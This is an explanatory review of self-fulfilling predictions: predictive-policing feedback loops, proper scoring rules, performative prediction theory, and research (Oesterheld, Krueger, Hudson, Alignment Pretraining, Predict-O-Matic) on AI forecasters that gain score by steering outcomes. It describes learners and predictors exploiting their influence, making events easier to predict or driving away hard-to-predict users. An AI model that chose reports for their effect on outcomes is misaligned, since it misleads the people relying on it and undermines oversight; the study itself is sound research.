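In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated how PredPol would direct police to drug crime in Oakland, California. They gave it the city's crime records and compared its predictions with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. When they added the crimes that patrols discovered to the program's data, its predictions moved well away from the estimate, and it kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods.

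Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained this result with a simple model in which an urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Every day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The mix of balls represents what the police believe about where crime happens.

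If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the mix of balls settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck, and further patrols don't correct it. Now suppose crime is slightly more common in one, so that a patrol has an 11% chance of discovering a crime in the black neighbourhood and a 10% chance in the red one. In the long run the share of black balls approaches 100%, and the officer almost never visits the red neighbourhood.

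Ensign and colleagues ran their urn simulation on Lum and Isaac's data for the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to one of the two areas, but in the simulation all of them ended up going there.

Real police forces also learn about crime from residents, and including these reports changes the urn model's results substantially. If residents' reports count as much as officers' own discoveries, the model's equations imply that the first area would get about 60% of patrols, roughly three percentage points too many. This calculation favors the police because it assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. PredPol did worse. In 300 simulated one-year runs, its patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle on the correct figure, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the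 researchers included many reports from residents.

The feedback loop in predictive policing has a fairly simple remedy if one knows how likely the police were to go to each place. If they go to one of two neighbourhoods 90% of the time, the program should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With this correction, both the urn model and PredPol came close to the right proportions on average. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes something similar for hospitals, where a system could give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced.

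The Oakland records are real, but both studies simulated the patrols. Neither shows how much this feedback loop has affected an actual police force. A commander who sent officers elsewhere, out of distrust for the program or for other reasons, would weaken the loop.

### Text that predicts how AI will behave

Language models learn from text that includes predictions that AI systems will deceive people and seek power, and a model told that it is an AI might behave accordingly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the material about AI, and having them choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of written scenarios. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AIs, as about 1% of the training text, raised bad choices from 45% to 51% on the scenarios that the documents covered.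 On other scenarios the rate stayed at 40%. After further training in safety and helpfulness, the same model made fewer bad choices than one trained without the extra documents, although Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such documents had a lasting bad effect. Filtering out most ordinary writing about AI lowered bad choices from 45% to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered them to 9%. The drop to 9% may partly reflect coaching, since the researchers wrote thousands of documents for each scenario, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios without any. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that good predictions can fulfil themselves than that bad ones can. It measured only answers to two-option questions, and its error bars reflect different wordings of the questions, not repeated training runs.

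### Separating a prediction's effect from its accuracy

None of these systems needed a goal to change outcomes. The radiotherapy model only relates tumour growth to survival, and PredPol only extrapolates from incident counts. A search of either program for a hidden aim would find nothing, and its predictions could easily look reassuring when checked against later records.

More sophisticated analysis of the same records may not show whether a prediction changed the outcome. In King and Mertens's example, a borrower went bankrupt after a low credit score made loans expensive. An analyst could test whether a bank's scoring model causes defaults in this way by comparing similar borrowers who received different predictions. But if the model applies one fixed rule, identical borrowers always receive identical predictions, so the analyst cannot make that comparison. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang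 (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that, in general, an analyst cannot determine the prediction's effect from such data.

They also describe some ways around the problem. The bank could add a little randomness to its predictions. It could also sort borrowers into a few grades, so that people just above and just below a boundary are nearly alike but pay different rates. All of their methods require the bank to have stored its predictions, and they argue that standard ways of collecting data need to change to include them.

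*We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that predictions which shape the world place new responsibilities on the people who develop and deploy them, and on regulators and policymakers. It adds that research on the ethics of algorithms has concentrated on bias, fairness and discrimination and has largely neglected this problem. The radiotherapy model supports this view, since it could treat patients of every race and sex alike and still cause twenty extra deaths. It seems that the developer of such a model should at least store its predictions and record what people did in response.

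A developer could also test the model's effect on patients before general use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give the model to a randomly chosen group of doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI has focused on predictive performance instead. In the radiotherapy example, a large enough trial would show that about 50% of patients survived for six months when their doctors used the model, compared with about 60% when their doctors did not.

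## What an accuracy score rewards when predictions change outcomes

In van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, the survival model scored better once the hospital used it, because withholding treatment made deaths easier to predict. Nobody intended this effect, but developers often choose between forecasts by their scores or train systems to score well. A forecast that affects its own outcome can score well either by matching the outcome or by making the outcome easier to match.

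### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. One of the oldest is squared error, also called the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the square of one minus the announced probability if the event happens, and the square of the announced probability if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Some rules that look sensible are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

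Squaring fixes this. Let q be the event's true probability and p the announced one. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q. The term q(1 − q) is the penalty that comes from the event's uncertainty. It is largest, at 0.25, when the odds are even, and it shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or not to happen.

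The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it zero probability scores minus infinity. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers train large language models on the negative of this score.

These rules reward honesty if the forecast leaves q alone. If people react to the forecast, q becomes f(p), and the expected squared error becomes

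f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

The forecaster can now influence both terms. An honest forecast, one with p = f(p), makes the second term zero, but a dishonest forecast may reduce the first term by more than it increases the second.

### A false forecast with a better score

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance of a petrol shortage in a town next week, and drivers who expect a shortage fill their tanks early. After a forecast p, the chance of a shortage is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The only honest forecast is 40%, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Its expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For any forecast p, the expected error is

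(0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.5p)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

This total is smallest at p = 0, so the newspaper gets its best score by announcing that a shortage is impossible. Drivers then stay calm, and the chance of a shortage is 20%, half what it would be after the honest forecast. The newspaper's forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the total. But the uncertainty of the event adds only 0.16 instead of 0.24, so the total falls to 0.20.

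The town has fewer shortages, although anybody who relied on the forecast runs out of petrol one week in five. The score would be the same if the event were a good one. Suppose the formula instead gave the chance that a charity appeal reaches its target, with donors more willing to give when success looks likely. Announcing zero would again score best, and it would halve the appeal's chances. If the formula were 0.3 + 0.5p, the honest forecast would be 60% and the best-scoring one 100%, which would raise the probability of success to 80%.

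Under the logarithmic score, the newspaper does best with a smaller lie. A forecast of zero would now bring an infinite penalty if a shortage occurred, and shortages would still occur. The best-scoring forecast is about 18%, but announcing it makes the chance of a shortage about 29%, so the newspaper still understates the risk by 11 percentage points.

### Stable and optimal models

In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, introduced performative prediction, a general theory of models that change the data they are about. A bank's credit model, for example, makes a separate prediction for each person, and its adjustable numbers, or parameters, set how much weight it puts on income and debts. θ stands for the full set of parameters. Ordinary machine learning looks for the θ with the lowest average error, or risk, on a fixed population. In performative prediction,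 the population depends on the model, and a function D, the distribution map, gives the population D(θ) that the bank will face after it deploys θ.

Predictions can change people's features as well as their outcomes. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers rearranging their finances to get a better result from the model. According to the survey, the idea of a distribution map is broad enough to include several older fields of machine learning as special cases.

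Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average error of model θ on the population that model φ produces. The performative risk of θ is Risk(θ, D(θ)), its error on the population that it produces itself. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ* is performatively stable if

Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every model θ.

This compares all the models on the population that θ* produces, rather than on the population each model would produce. In the petrol example, a model is just a number. The stable one is 40%, because 40% is the best forecast in a town that has heard 40%, but the optimal one is zero.

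A bank can check whether its model is stable by collecting current data and looking for a model that fits the data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. The bank has no such check for whether its model is optimal, because data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform once deployed.

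They also split performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part measures how well the replacement fits the present population, and they call reducing it learning. The part in brackets measures how much the replacement gains or loses by changing the population, which they call steering. Suppose the newspaper has been announcing 40% and switches to zero. In a town where shortages have a 40% chance, a forecast of zero has an error of 0.40, much worse than the 0.24 for a forecast of 40%. But the switch lowers the chance of a shortage, which takes 0.20 off the error and leaves 0.20. The new forecast scores better only because it changes the town. It would score the same if the newspaper had printed zero by mistake, so a gain of this kind doesn't show that anyone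 chose the forecast for its effect.

The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same population. This probably doesn't hold for a newspaper that announces zero every week and is wrong every fifth week, because drivers would stop listening. Góis and colleagues, whose work Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite, have extended the theory to cases in which inaccurate predictions make people trust the forecaster less. People would then react less to its forecasts, which would reduce the reward for lying. This loss of trust would offer less protection against a forecast that is nearly accurate because people believed it.

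### When retraining settles down

The 2020 theory identifies conditions under which repeated retraining on recent data converges to a stable model. They involve three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the population can shift when the parameters move by one unit. The shift between two populations is the least average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one into the other.
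- γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β measures how much the slope of the error, as a function of the parameters, can change when a data point moves by one unit.

If ε < γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so there is exactly one stable model and retraining approaches it at that rate or faster from any starting point. The theorem requires the error to be both sharply curved and smooth, and the reaction to be weak enough. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that if any one of these three conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

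For the petrol forecast with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable forecast of 40% halves each time. If the newspaper starts at zero and each week announces the chance of a shortage that its previous forecast produced, it announces 20%, then 30%, 35% and 37.5%, approaching 40%. Its expected error rises from 0.20 to 0.22, 0.23 and 0.235, approaching 0.24. Each revised forecast would have been more accurate for the previous week, but announcing it increases the newspaper's expected error.

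The stable model and the optimal one can't be far apart if people react weakly. Suppose the distance between them is d. On the stable model's population, the optimal model has the higher error, by at least γd²/2. It has to make up for that by producing a more favourable population. Its population is at most εd away, so it gains at most Lεd, where L is the most that the error can change when a data point moves by one unit. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives

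d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

In the petrol example L is 1, so the bound is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. A developer could shrink the bound by adding a penalty that increases the curvature of the error. But Oesterheld and colleagues object that the score would then no longer be proper, so it would stop rewarding honesty even for forecasts that don't influence anything.

Later work has relaxed the conditions for reaching stability. Developers can adjust the parameters slightly after each new data point instead of finding the best model at each round, provided that the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. They can release a new model after every adjustment or make many adjustments between releases, which takes more data but fewer releases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that frequent releases work well when people react weakly to the model, and that rarer releases lead to faster convergence when people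 react strongly.

The limit on sensitivity was a more serious restriction. It excludes a school whose counsellors give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold, because a tiny change in the prediction can then cause a large change in the outcome. Perdomo removed the limit for yes-or-no outcomes when predictions affect the outcomes but not the features. His method finds partly random forecasts, which are also stable if the forecaster chooses suitable accuracy tests.

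*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further and proves convergence for any distribution map and every learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero. Regret here is the algorithm's total error minus that of the best single model, judged afterwards on the same data. Like the definition of stability, this comparison leaves out what the other models would have done to the population. An algorithm that does well by this standard therefore reaches a stable result, though that result may be a random mixture of models rather than a single one.

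### A stable forecast with the worst score

Perdomo also shows that stability guarantees little. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Like the traffic service that tossed a coin, a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% will be right on average, and will do well on any test that treats such close forecasts nearly alike. The expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast can get in this example. Announcing 0% would make the event's probability 1%, and announcing 100% would make it 99%. Either forecast would have an expected squared error of 0.01.

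The forecasts keep the event's probability at 50%, but from the records the forecaster looks like an excellent predictor of an event that is simply a coin toss. Perdomo concludes that in such settings a good predictor needs to steer outcomes as well as match them.

Oesterheld and colleagues have nearly the opposite aim. They want a forecaster to have no incentive except to be honest, and they treat any other incentive as a danger in a very capable AI system. The two positions partly answer different questions. Perdomo is right that passing accuracy tests does not show that a forecaster has done as well as possible, but squared error gives no guidance about which outcome the forecaster should bring about. In his own example, a forecaster gets the same score whether it makes an event almost never happen or almost always happen, and that difference is what matters for a heart attack or a graduation.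 He notes that a developer can replace squared error with a loss that rewards desirable outcomes directly, but the system is then no longer just a predictor.

### How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast is

The petrol formula is not a freak case. For squared error, a little calculus shows that any best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, roughly how many points the true probability rises when the forecast rises by one point. The left side is the forecast's inaccuracy. It is zero only if the slope is zero at that point or the forecast happens to be exactly 50%.

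Oesterheld and colleagues prove a much more general result. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't favour any particular value or slope too heavily, then under any strictly proper rule that is smooth enough, the probability is zero that a best-scoring forecast is also honest. This leaves aside forecasts that make some outcome certain or impossible. Choosing a different strictly proper rule doesn't solve the problem. For every such rule and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function under which that forecast is the only honest one and some dishonest forecast scores better.

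The forecast's inaccuracy is at most the strength of people's reaction multiplied by a ratio that depends on the scoring rule. The numerator is how fast an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the true probability changes, which measures the incentive to influence the outcome. The denominator is how sharply the rule penalizes misreporting. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the inaccuracy can't exceed half the steepest slope of the reaction function.

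The table applies this to straight-line reaction functions. In every row, the only honest forecast is 40%, and its expected squared error is 0.24.

| Slope | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting probability | Inaccuracy, in points | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 36.7% | 39.3% | 2.7 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 32% | 12 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 20 | 0.200 |
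| 0.7 | 0% | 12% | 12 | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 4% | 4 | 0.040 |

When the reaction is weak, the best-scoring forecast is almost honest and barely affects the event. As the reaction gets stronger, the forecast's error grows at first, then shrinks because the event's probability moves closer to whatever the forecaster announces. In the last row the forecast is only four points off, so an auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes might be satisfied. But the event has a 4% chance after this forecast, and it would have had a 40% chance after an honest one.

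Oesterheld and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which an event has an 80% chance if the forecast is 80% or higher. Each point the forecast falls below 80% lowers that chance by 0.97 points. The only honest forecast is 80%. If the forecaster announces zero instead, the chance drops to 2.4%, and the expected squared error drops from 0.16 to 0.024. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule permits cases like this, in which the best-scoring forecast is nearly accurate but almost as far as possible from the only honest one. A small gap between forecasts and outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a powerful forecaster isn't steering outcomes.

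### The simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large the errors tend to be. For yes-or-no events, they tried straight-line reaction functions with slopes from 0 to 1 and honest forecasts at every level. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst inaccuracy was as large as their bounds allow. At a slope of 0.5, the bounds are 25 percentage points for squared error and about 11 for the logarithmic score.

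They then considered events with five possible outcomes and drew 1,000 straight-line reaction functions at random, of which 948 gave a result within two minutes. Under squared error, the average inaccuracy was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives an error of about that size. The middle half of the errors fell between 0.04 and 0.14. The errors depended on how strongly people reacted, and even more on how far the honest forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances.

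These numbers come from invented reactions, so we can't use them to estimate how badly a real forecaster would misreport. Some real reactions are weak. If forecasts moved events about as much as teachers' expectations move pupils' results, with a slope of 0.1 to 0.2, the bound for squared error would be 5 to 10 points and, judging from the table, the actual error would often be smaller. Reactions may be stronger in bank runs, since depositors have good reason to care what other depositors have heard.

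### A repair for two outcomes

For yes-or-no events, a designer can make the inaccuracy as small as they like by changing the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential scoring rule, in which the penalty for a small misreport grows in proportion to e^(Kp) as the forecast p rises, where K is a constant the designer chooses. At a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the inaccuracy is f′(p)/K, so a large K makes it small. If the slope f′ never exceeds 1 and the designer will accept an error of one percentage point, K = 100 is enough.

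The difficulty is that the stakes become extremely uneven. With K = 100, the score penalizes a small misreport near 67% about 17 million times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. If a human forecaster lost one cent for the misreport near 50%, they would lose about $170,000 for the one near 67%. An AI system trained on such a score might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large. The researchers prove that any proper rule that guarantees small errors must have stakes that grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even if it only covers probabilities between 25% and 75%.

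With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule, even an impractical one, can rule out all inaccuracy. Some amount remains for any given strength of reaction, and when reactions are weak this amount is proportional to their strength.

The proof is geometric. Each possible forecast for three outcomes is a point in a triangle. An honest forecaster expects a higher score at some points than at others, and contour lines connect the points with equal expected scores. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function under which moving the forecast along a contour shifts the true probabilities toward points with higher expected scores. The forecaster gains more from this shift than it loses by misreporting. With only two outcomes, the triangle shrinks to a line, which leaves no contour to move along. With three, every proper rule has contours that can be exploited this way, so even an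 election with three candidates has too many outcomes for the repair to work.

### The bank run and the pull towards predictable outcomes

The newspaper in the bank-run example had three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected squared error is 0.09 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.24 for the 60% forecast. A forecaster scored this way and restricted to honest answers would therefore be indifferent between runs at one bank in ten and runs at nine in ten.

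Dishonest forecasts do better. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the reaction function gives a true probability of

f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946.

The expected squared error is 1 − 0.946 = 0.054, the lowest that any forecast can achieve. The best low forecast is about 3%, which leads to an 8% chance of a run and an expected squared error of 0.078. The newspaper therefore maximizes its score by making a run 94.6% likely, although it could have announced 10% and been right. Under the logarithmic score, the best forecast is still high, at about 97%, with a 94% chance of a run.

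The forecast of a certain run scores best because depositors respond slightly more completely to it than to a forecast of perfect safety. The forecast of 100% ends up 5.4 points from the truth, whereas a forecast of zero would be 8.1 points off. The score does not include depositors' losses, so it would favour the forecast of zero only if these errors were reversed.

Every strictly proper scoring rule creates this pull towards one end or the other, not just squared error. Suppose a forecaster knows only that an event has a 50% chance, and then learns whether it belongs to a group with a 10% chance or to an equally large group with a 90% chance. The honest report changes from 50% to 10% or 90%, so under a strictly proper rule the honest forecaster's expected score, averaged over the two groups, must rise. The same holds for any other pair of probabilities and the point between them, so a graph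 of the expected honest score curves upwards and is highest at one of its ends. When there are several honest forecasts, the best-scoring one is therefore the lowest or the highest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of outcomes.

A rule that rewards information in this way also rewards a more predictable world. A forecaster can become more certain by learning more about the banks or by frightening their depositors, and either can improve the score.

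The exponential rule makes the newspaper nearly honest, but it still favours the honest forecast of 90%, because an honest forecaster's expected score rises steeply with p. A designer could reverse the result by asking for the probability that there will be no run. The same rule would then favour a forecast of a 90% chance of no run, so a seemingly minor choice of wording would determine what happened to the banks.

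### Maximizing a score and being trained on one

These theorems describe the forecast that gets the best score, but they do not show that a system trained on the score would give it. Oesterheld and colleagues assume an expert who knows how people will react, works out the expected score of every possible announcement and picks the best. Somebody could build such a system, but training a model on accuracy may not produce one.

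Retraining is one reason for doubt. It led the petrol forecast away from zero and towards 40%, because every update treated the latest data as given. Oesterheld and colleagues describe another possibility, a system that has learned from historical records to report whatever its model of the world implies, without considering the report's effects. If that model correctly anticipates people's reactions, the report and the model will keep adjusting to each other and can only settle on an honest forecast. Which one they reach depends on where they started, not on which scores best. The researchers also find that a prediction market should end up close to an honest forecast if each trader has little effect on the price, since a small trader can profit from predicting the outcome but not from changing it.

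Finding the performatively optimal model, however, usually takes deliberate work. The performative risk can have several local minima even when the ordinary error has only one, so a search that makes only small improvements may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that explore more widely, but these require deploying different models and observing how the population responds to each. A developer who used them to maximize accuracy alone would be experimenting on the public to find out which forecasts make people easiest to predict.

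## Whether ordinary training yields a predictor that steers

Suppose a developer trains a forecasting model on ten years of records about petrol shortages. For each week in the records, the model gives a probability of a shortage, and the training program adjusts the model slightly to bring that probability closer to what happened. If the model gives a 90% chance of a shortage in some week of 2019, no driver hears about it and the record for that week stays the same. The model can lower its error only by predicting better. Training never rewards it for changing the future, so, the argument goes, it should not learn to do so.

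Part of this argument survives even if the developer trains the model in a town that reads its forecasts. Most modern models learn by gradient descent, a procedure that calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed a little, and then nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces it. Let y be 1 if a shortage occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error of a forecast p is (p − y)², and its slope with respect to p is 2(p − y). This calculation treats y as fixed. Averaged over many weeks, the slope is 2(p − f(p)), where f is the reaction function. But the forecast also changes the chance of a shortage, so the true slope of the expected error is

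2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

Ordinary gradient descent leaves out the part after the plus sign, the influence term. In the earlier petrol example, f(p) was 0.2 + 0.5p, so the first part is p − 0.4 and the influence term is 0.5 − p. Using only the first part, gradient descent moves the forecast to 40%, the honest figure. If the influence term is included, the two parts add up to a slope of 0.1 at every p, so gradient descent lowers the forecast to zero.

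### The parable of Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, dramatized the dispute in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, an October 2019 short story whose characters argue about how a general prediction machine will behave as it learns. The story has more votes than any other post in LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* collection.

An intern points out that for some questions several different answers would each come true if the machine gave them, so it must choose one. A mathematician thinks this misdescribes how the machine learns. Training adjusts its answers towards what happened, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any output that scores well, regardless of why. A machine that learns by correction may never settle on a self-fulfilling answer and could keep cycling between answers. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market,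 in which a trader can profit by secretly causing an event that the other traders think unlikely.

Demski did not mean any of the characters to be entirely right. The mathematician's account fits the gradient calculation above, and the traffic forecasts for the bridge did go back and forth without settling. But the intern's problem remains, because a newspaper that could truthfully announce a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run has to print something, however its AI learned. The economist's comparison matters if predictors, or parts of one predictor, compete on their track records.

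John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, defended the reassuring view in reply to the story. Learning programs treat data about themselves like any other data, so a predictor's model of the world may include a machine that makes predictions, but not identify that machine as the predictor itself. To look for a self-fulfilling prophecy, a predictor must also check whether a prediction would still be true once published. For example, a stock analyst might think a company is overvalued, but realize that saying so in a column would make investors sell and so correct the price. The analyst then drops the column and looks for one that would remain true after publication. Plain prediction doesn't include this check, and John_Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of how a predictor without it could go wrong.

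### Rewarding the score instead of correcting the answer

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence even if nobody deliberately includes the influence term in its training. The model might search for predictions that score well. Something other than gradient descent, such as competition between models, might select for influence. A model that learned only from past data might behave differently once it has influence. Or developers might build powerful models by methods that don't use gradients.

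Hudson's own experiments cover the more direct case, in which training includes the influence term. A small neural network predicted which of eight outcomes would follow from each of eight actions. A simulated decision-maker then tended to take the action whose predicted results it ranked highest. Hudson calculated the gradient through this decision, so the network's updates reflected how its predictions changed the choice. The network became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because it had steered the choice towards actions easy to predict. Its accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When Hudson removed the influence term from the training of a network that had already learned to steer, the steering weakened.

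A developer can also include the influence term without writing it down. Suppose the newspaper announces a 30% chance of a shortage in some weeks and 50% in others. By the earlier formula, the expected errors are 0.23 and 0.25. Even without a model of how drivers react, a program that reinforces whichever announcement scores better will favour 30%, then try lower figures and end up at zero. Lukas Finnveden made this point in the comments on John_Maxwell's post. He worried that developers might let a predictor forecast real events, score it when the results came in, and think this was ordinary training when it was closer to reinforcement learning.

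Finnveden is right about a program that tries things and keeps what works. But a program that learns from live events still leaves out the influence term if it uses each week's outcome only to correct that week's forecast. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning after the models have learned to predict text. That training would reward influence on events if the reward depended on what happened after people read the answers, but not if the questions were about events already over.

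A hospital example from Hudson shows how much this difference can matter. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Gradient descent never settles on a forecast for these patients. Forecasts below the threshold turn out too low, so the program raises them until they cross 70%. The patients then get extra care, the forecasts turn out too high, and the program lowers them. If the adjustments are small, about two patients in seven get extra care and about 70% die. A forecaster that maximizes its expected score would announce exactly 70% every time, so none of these patients would get extra care and 90% would die.

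### Selecting between predictors

A developer who compares whole predictors by their results can also reward influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. One example is a system that predicts what a website's users will click. It can become more accurate by learning users' tastes, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls the incentive to drive users away "hidden" as long as the system behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

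The first test is a guessing game. In each round, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round will be exactly zero. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier. A learner that makes such guesses fails the test.

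The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round, regardless of the previous move, but reduces the next round's reward by one point. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner only on the present round's reward, so it should defect.

Learners passed both tests almost every time under ordinary training. The researchers then added population-based training, a kind of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. It trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as learning speed. The measure of success stayed the same, but many learners now failed by guessing above 0.5 or cooperating with their future selves. They failed more often when the population was large and the replacements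 were frequent.

One explanation is that the replacements reward results over a longer period than each learner's own training does. This doesn't explain why learners also failed when the program replaced the worst of them after every round, since it then judged them over no longer a period than their training did. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the program also favors cooperation because a learner's behavior is correlated between rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the program compares scores.

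Control experiments supported both explanations. A different kind of meta-learning produced cooperation only when it added up rewards over several rounds. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, sometimes produced cooperation without meta-learning. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time, although its training counted only immediate rewards.

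The researchers also simulated a news site. They built it so that seeing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner and changed both the mix of users and their interests faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with population-based training caused larger changes than equally accurate ones without it. Below 60%, they caused smaller changes. Because the effects on users were built in, the simulation can't show how large they are on a real site.

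Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that makes the next round easier then passes the benefit to another learner and gains no advantage over its rivals. In both tests, this brought the failures close to the level of ordinary training, although groups of ten learners with replacements after every round still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well on the simulated news site.

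It seems that selection rewards influence when predictors differ in how they affect events and each gains more than its rivals from its own effects. Ten economists who forecast the same national inflation rate would mostly share any benefit from making inflation steadier, whereas ten firms that sell forecasts to separate groups of customers would each keep most of the benefit from their own influence. Hudson includes economic competition among the pressures that could produce this behaviour. Gradient-free training methods would raise the same problem if they tested complete systems on live events and kept the best scorers, but scoring the systems only on old records would not reward influence.

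Like the earlier experiments by Krueger and colleagues, Hudson's used small networks in an invented setting. Hudson's also had the influence term put in by hand. Hudson suggests trying more complex environments with real data. Both sets of experiments are good evidence that learners can exploit their influence when training rewards it, but much weaker evidence about what a large language model would do after training that doesn't reward it.

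### Search inside the model

A model might also calculate the influence term itself. This would require training on past records to produce a procedure inside the model that considers possible forecasts, works out the score each would get once people had heard it, and outputs the one that scores best. The model would have to represent its own forecast as a cause of events and choose by expected score instead of reporting what it expects to happen.

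In a post on how the training of oracles leaves their behaviour open, Rubi and Johannes give a reason to doubt that training would produce a model that chooses its reports to maximize its score. Such a model has to estimate probabilities, just as a model that reports its estimates does, and then do further calculations to decide what to report. On past records these calculations make no difference, because under a proper scoring rule the honest report already scores best. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, so it should favour honest reporting.

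Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with John_Maxwell on grounds of simplicity. If the data contain so much about the predictor that it has to model itself, the network would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its model of the world. Sharing one set of machinery would be simpler, and the predictor would in effect have identified itself. John_Maxwell replied that a network might predict its own outputs very easily and still not recognize them as its own, just as someone who sees a stapler in different parts of an office may know how staplers behave without realizing that it is always the same one.

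Hubinger's argument seems plausible for models that learn from text about AI systems, including themselves. But it doesn't show that these models would steer. A model that recognized its forecasts as its own could work out their effects, but it would still need some tendency to choose forecasts for those effects.

### What past data leave open

Training on old records never rewards influence, which the opening argument relied on, but it never penalizes influence either. Rubi and Johannes point out that many policies fit past records equally well and differ only once people start to act on the predictions. A model might predict the world as it will be after its answer, or as it would have been without any answer. It might try to make each prediction as accurate as possible separately, or try to be accurate over all the questions it will ever receive. In the latter case, it could gain from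 answers that lead people to ask it many easy questions. It might even try to make an old prediction come true if it got the chance.

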